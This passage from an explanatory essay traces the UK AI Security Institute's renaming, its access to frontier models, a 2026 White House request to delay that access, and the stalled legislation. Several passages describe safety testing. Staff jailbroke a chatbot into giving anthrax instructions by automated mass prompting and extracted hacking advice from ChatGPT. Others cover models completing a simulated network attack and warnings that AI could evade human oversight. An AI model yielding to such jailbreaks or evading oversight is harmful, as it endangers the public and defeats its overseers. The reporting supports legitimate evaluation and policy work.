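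The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that testing falls short even when companies cooperate. A company that gives access usually lets testers only send prompts to the model, without seeing its training data. It can also change the model afterwards, so the public gets a different version from the one tested. And if the testers find something alarming, they cannot stop the release. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to letting a drug company set the standards for its own trials while the regulator has no power to refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to let the AI Safety Institute and other regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and block products that seemed too dangerous. It estimated that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that the industry might have to help pay.

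This proposal is in some tension with the rest of the article, which shares AlgoSoc's doubts about testing models in isolation. If those doubts are justified, forcing companies to hand over models for the same tests would not achieve much. The Ada Lovelace Institute answered that the AI Safety Institute should also work with industry-specific regulators and test AI products in the settings where people use them.

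Its claim that testing is "only meaningful" with the power to block a release is too strong. Voluntary testing can work when a company is willing to fix what the testers find. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Legal powers would matter most when a company refuses access or ignores the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute was still calling for powers to compel access in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

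## The change of name in 2025 and the institute's access to models since

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. No independent publication appears to discuss how POLITICO covered the renaming, so the best evidence about the change comes from official documents and other outlets.

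### What the new name changed

Kyle wanted a name that matched the institute's work on serious risks with security implications. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study such crimes with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, and look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also assess frontier models with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

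Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave another reason in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Testing an open model doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, because anyone can do it once the developer has published the weights.

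Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to both Houses, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he wrote that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth, still the chair, also said the focus had been on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which included bias and misinformation. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

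Meyer overstated the change, though. The subject that the institute most clearly gave up was bias, but he wrote that it was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. Later in 2025 the institute published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. And in his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's international report on the possibility that models themselves could become dangerous, as well as the people misusing them.

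Meyer thought Britain was "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. Both countries had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week, and Trump had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Axios, which reported the new name before Kyle announced it, also mentioned Vice President JD Vance's remark in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". This evidence is circumstantial. Neither outlet quoted an official who said Britain had changed the name to please Washington, and Axios noted that a bipartisan bill to replace the American institute with one without "safety" in its name got through committee in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The exclusion of bias and free speech fits Meyer's reading better than the name does, because a body that works on weapons and cyberattacks had no obvious need to announce which other subjects it would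 not cover.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at AI Now, took the work with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models. She argued that those uses are themselves a security risk because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating this, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems too early. She said evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

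The government had announced one such partnership in the same press release. Anthropic agreed to explore how its assistant Claude could improve public services, and Britain hoped to sign similar agreements with other AI companies. A different part of government, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the deal, but ministers now hoped to use the products of a company whose models their institute was testing. There is no sign that this softened the institute's findings. By May 2026 its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude, according to The Star. The newspaper also reported that Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, had sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can only partly check its independence.

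### Which models the institute has tested

The institute's access improved after April 2024, when POLITICO reported that only Google DeepMind had let it test an unreleased model and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had given no such access. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release.

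In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested "over 30 models" since November 2023. The total combines tests before and after release, so it doesn't show how often companies gave early access. It is also a poor guide to recent activity, because Narayan gave the same figure in April 2026. He named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies whose models the institute had tested. The Commons committee had asked in 2024 whether developers changed anything as a result of the tests. Narayan said that the institute's findings led to "tangible changes" before deployment, but he gave no example.

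The Star described how such changes come about. Its reporter watched four of the institute's staff ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies receive the results, try to fix the problem and report back. It is unclear from the article whether the ChatGPT test took place before the model's release.

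In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided pre-deployment access to their latest models, as the MP assumed Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3, released in late 2025. In the answer where he refused to give a "running commentary", Narayan neither confirmed nor disputed that assumption. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and said that the institute aims to publish results where it can. The public therefore can't tell whether a company refused access or gave it and the results were kept secret. This matters most for xAI and Meta, which were at the Bletchley testing session but are not among the companies Narayan named in April, although he gave those names only as examples.

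The institute's best-known success came that same month. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, fearing people would use it to find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. According to The Star, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Around that time, the institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

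The institute's money and staff may help explain why Anthropic chose it. It had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million for the year. But the UK institute's researchers still got no information about how companies had trained their models, which the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained about two years earlier.

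### POLITICO's report on the White House request

On 24 September 2026 POLITICO's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told POLITICO that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

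This report has firmer support than the one from April 2024. POLITICO spoke to the official and to a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, whereas in 2024 ministers refused to say which models the institute had seen.

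Anthropic seems to have complied. It had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and it said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied, because it declined to comment. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute could still test the new models once they were on sale, but it could not do the same with Mythos 5.1.

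The policy was probably new, since the institute had tested Mythos Preview in April, although American testers may have examined that model first. Washington had tightened its control during the summer. Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote in October that an executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the American review lasts until the day of release and the British institute has to wait for it to finish, the institute gets no pre-deployment access.

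The official's reasoning resembles Meta's in 2024 and fits the Chair's Statement equally well. But in 2026, companies that had been willing to give Britain access came under pressure from their own government to refuse it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) does not name the models, and some may already have been on sale.

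Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between POLITICO's report and the Telegraph's. It was actually longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before POLITICO published its report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer take early access for granted and should build up other work. For example, it could set standards for British firms that evaluate AI and help government departments decide which of those firms to trust. It could also study ways to verify developers' claims or trace what AI agents have done, and other countries might accept its findings more readily because it belongs to neither the United States nor China.

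Some of this would make the institute less dependent on the companies, since institutes abroad already use its free testing software, Inspect. But private evaluators also need developers' permission, so a larger British testing industry would have the same problem unless a law or contract guaranteed access.

### The promised law and the directors' letter

In opposition, Labour had promised to require independent testing before release. In January 2025, now in government, it pledged to give the institute a basis in an Act of Parliament. This was a different promise, because an Act can establish an institute without giving it any power over companies. By December 2026 the government had kept neither promise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that the institute had no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change this.

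Ministers gave mixed signals that autumn. On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." His plans concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as hospitals and utilities. He wanted to explore how it could protect them from AI systems that evade human oversight, and how officials might learn of serious incidents and near misses. He offered developers only advice, which was not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

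The bill may go further than that. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote on 24 October that the government had tabled a clause that would give it "very broad discretion to inspect AI companies" anywhere in the world and to test their platforms. If Smith is right, ministers were seeking a power close to the one the Ada Lovelace Institute had demanded. Five weeks later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarised the bill without mentioning this power. Parliament had not yet passed the bill.

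That summary accompanied a letter from the institute's directors to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and the institute published it the next day at Burnham's request. They warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, but called themselves "highly uncertain".

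Some of the evidence came from the institute, which had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). When models improve this quickly, a few weeks' delay in testing matters more than it did in 2023.

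Burnham responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the institute. He also said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. One of the compact's four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to testing. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted an international agreement before it introduced a dedicated AI law.

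On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He told the BBC that the United States and China dominate frontier AI and that a British law could restrict access to technology from overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain might lose the newest models, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*.

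Reynolds has a point about the limits of British law. Parliament can set conditions for companies that want to sell in Britain, but that gives it little power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A company could also face a British legal demand that conflicts with an American request to wait. But Britain had no such law in September 2026, and the institute still lost access to new models.
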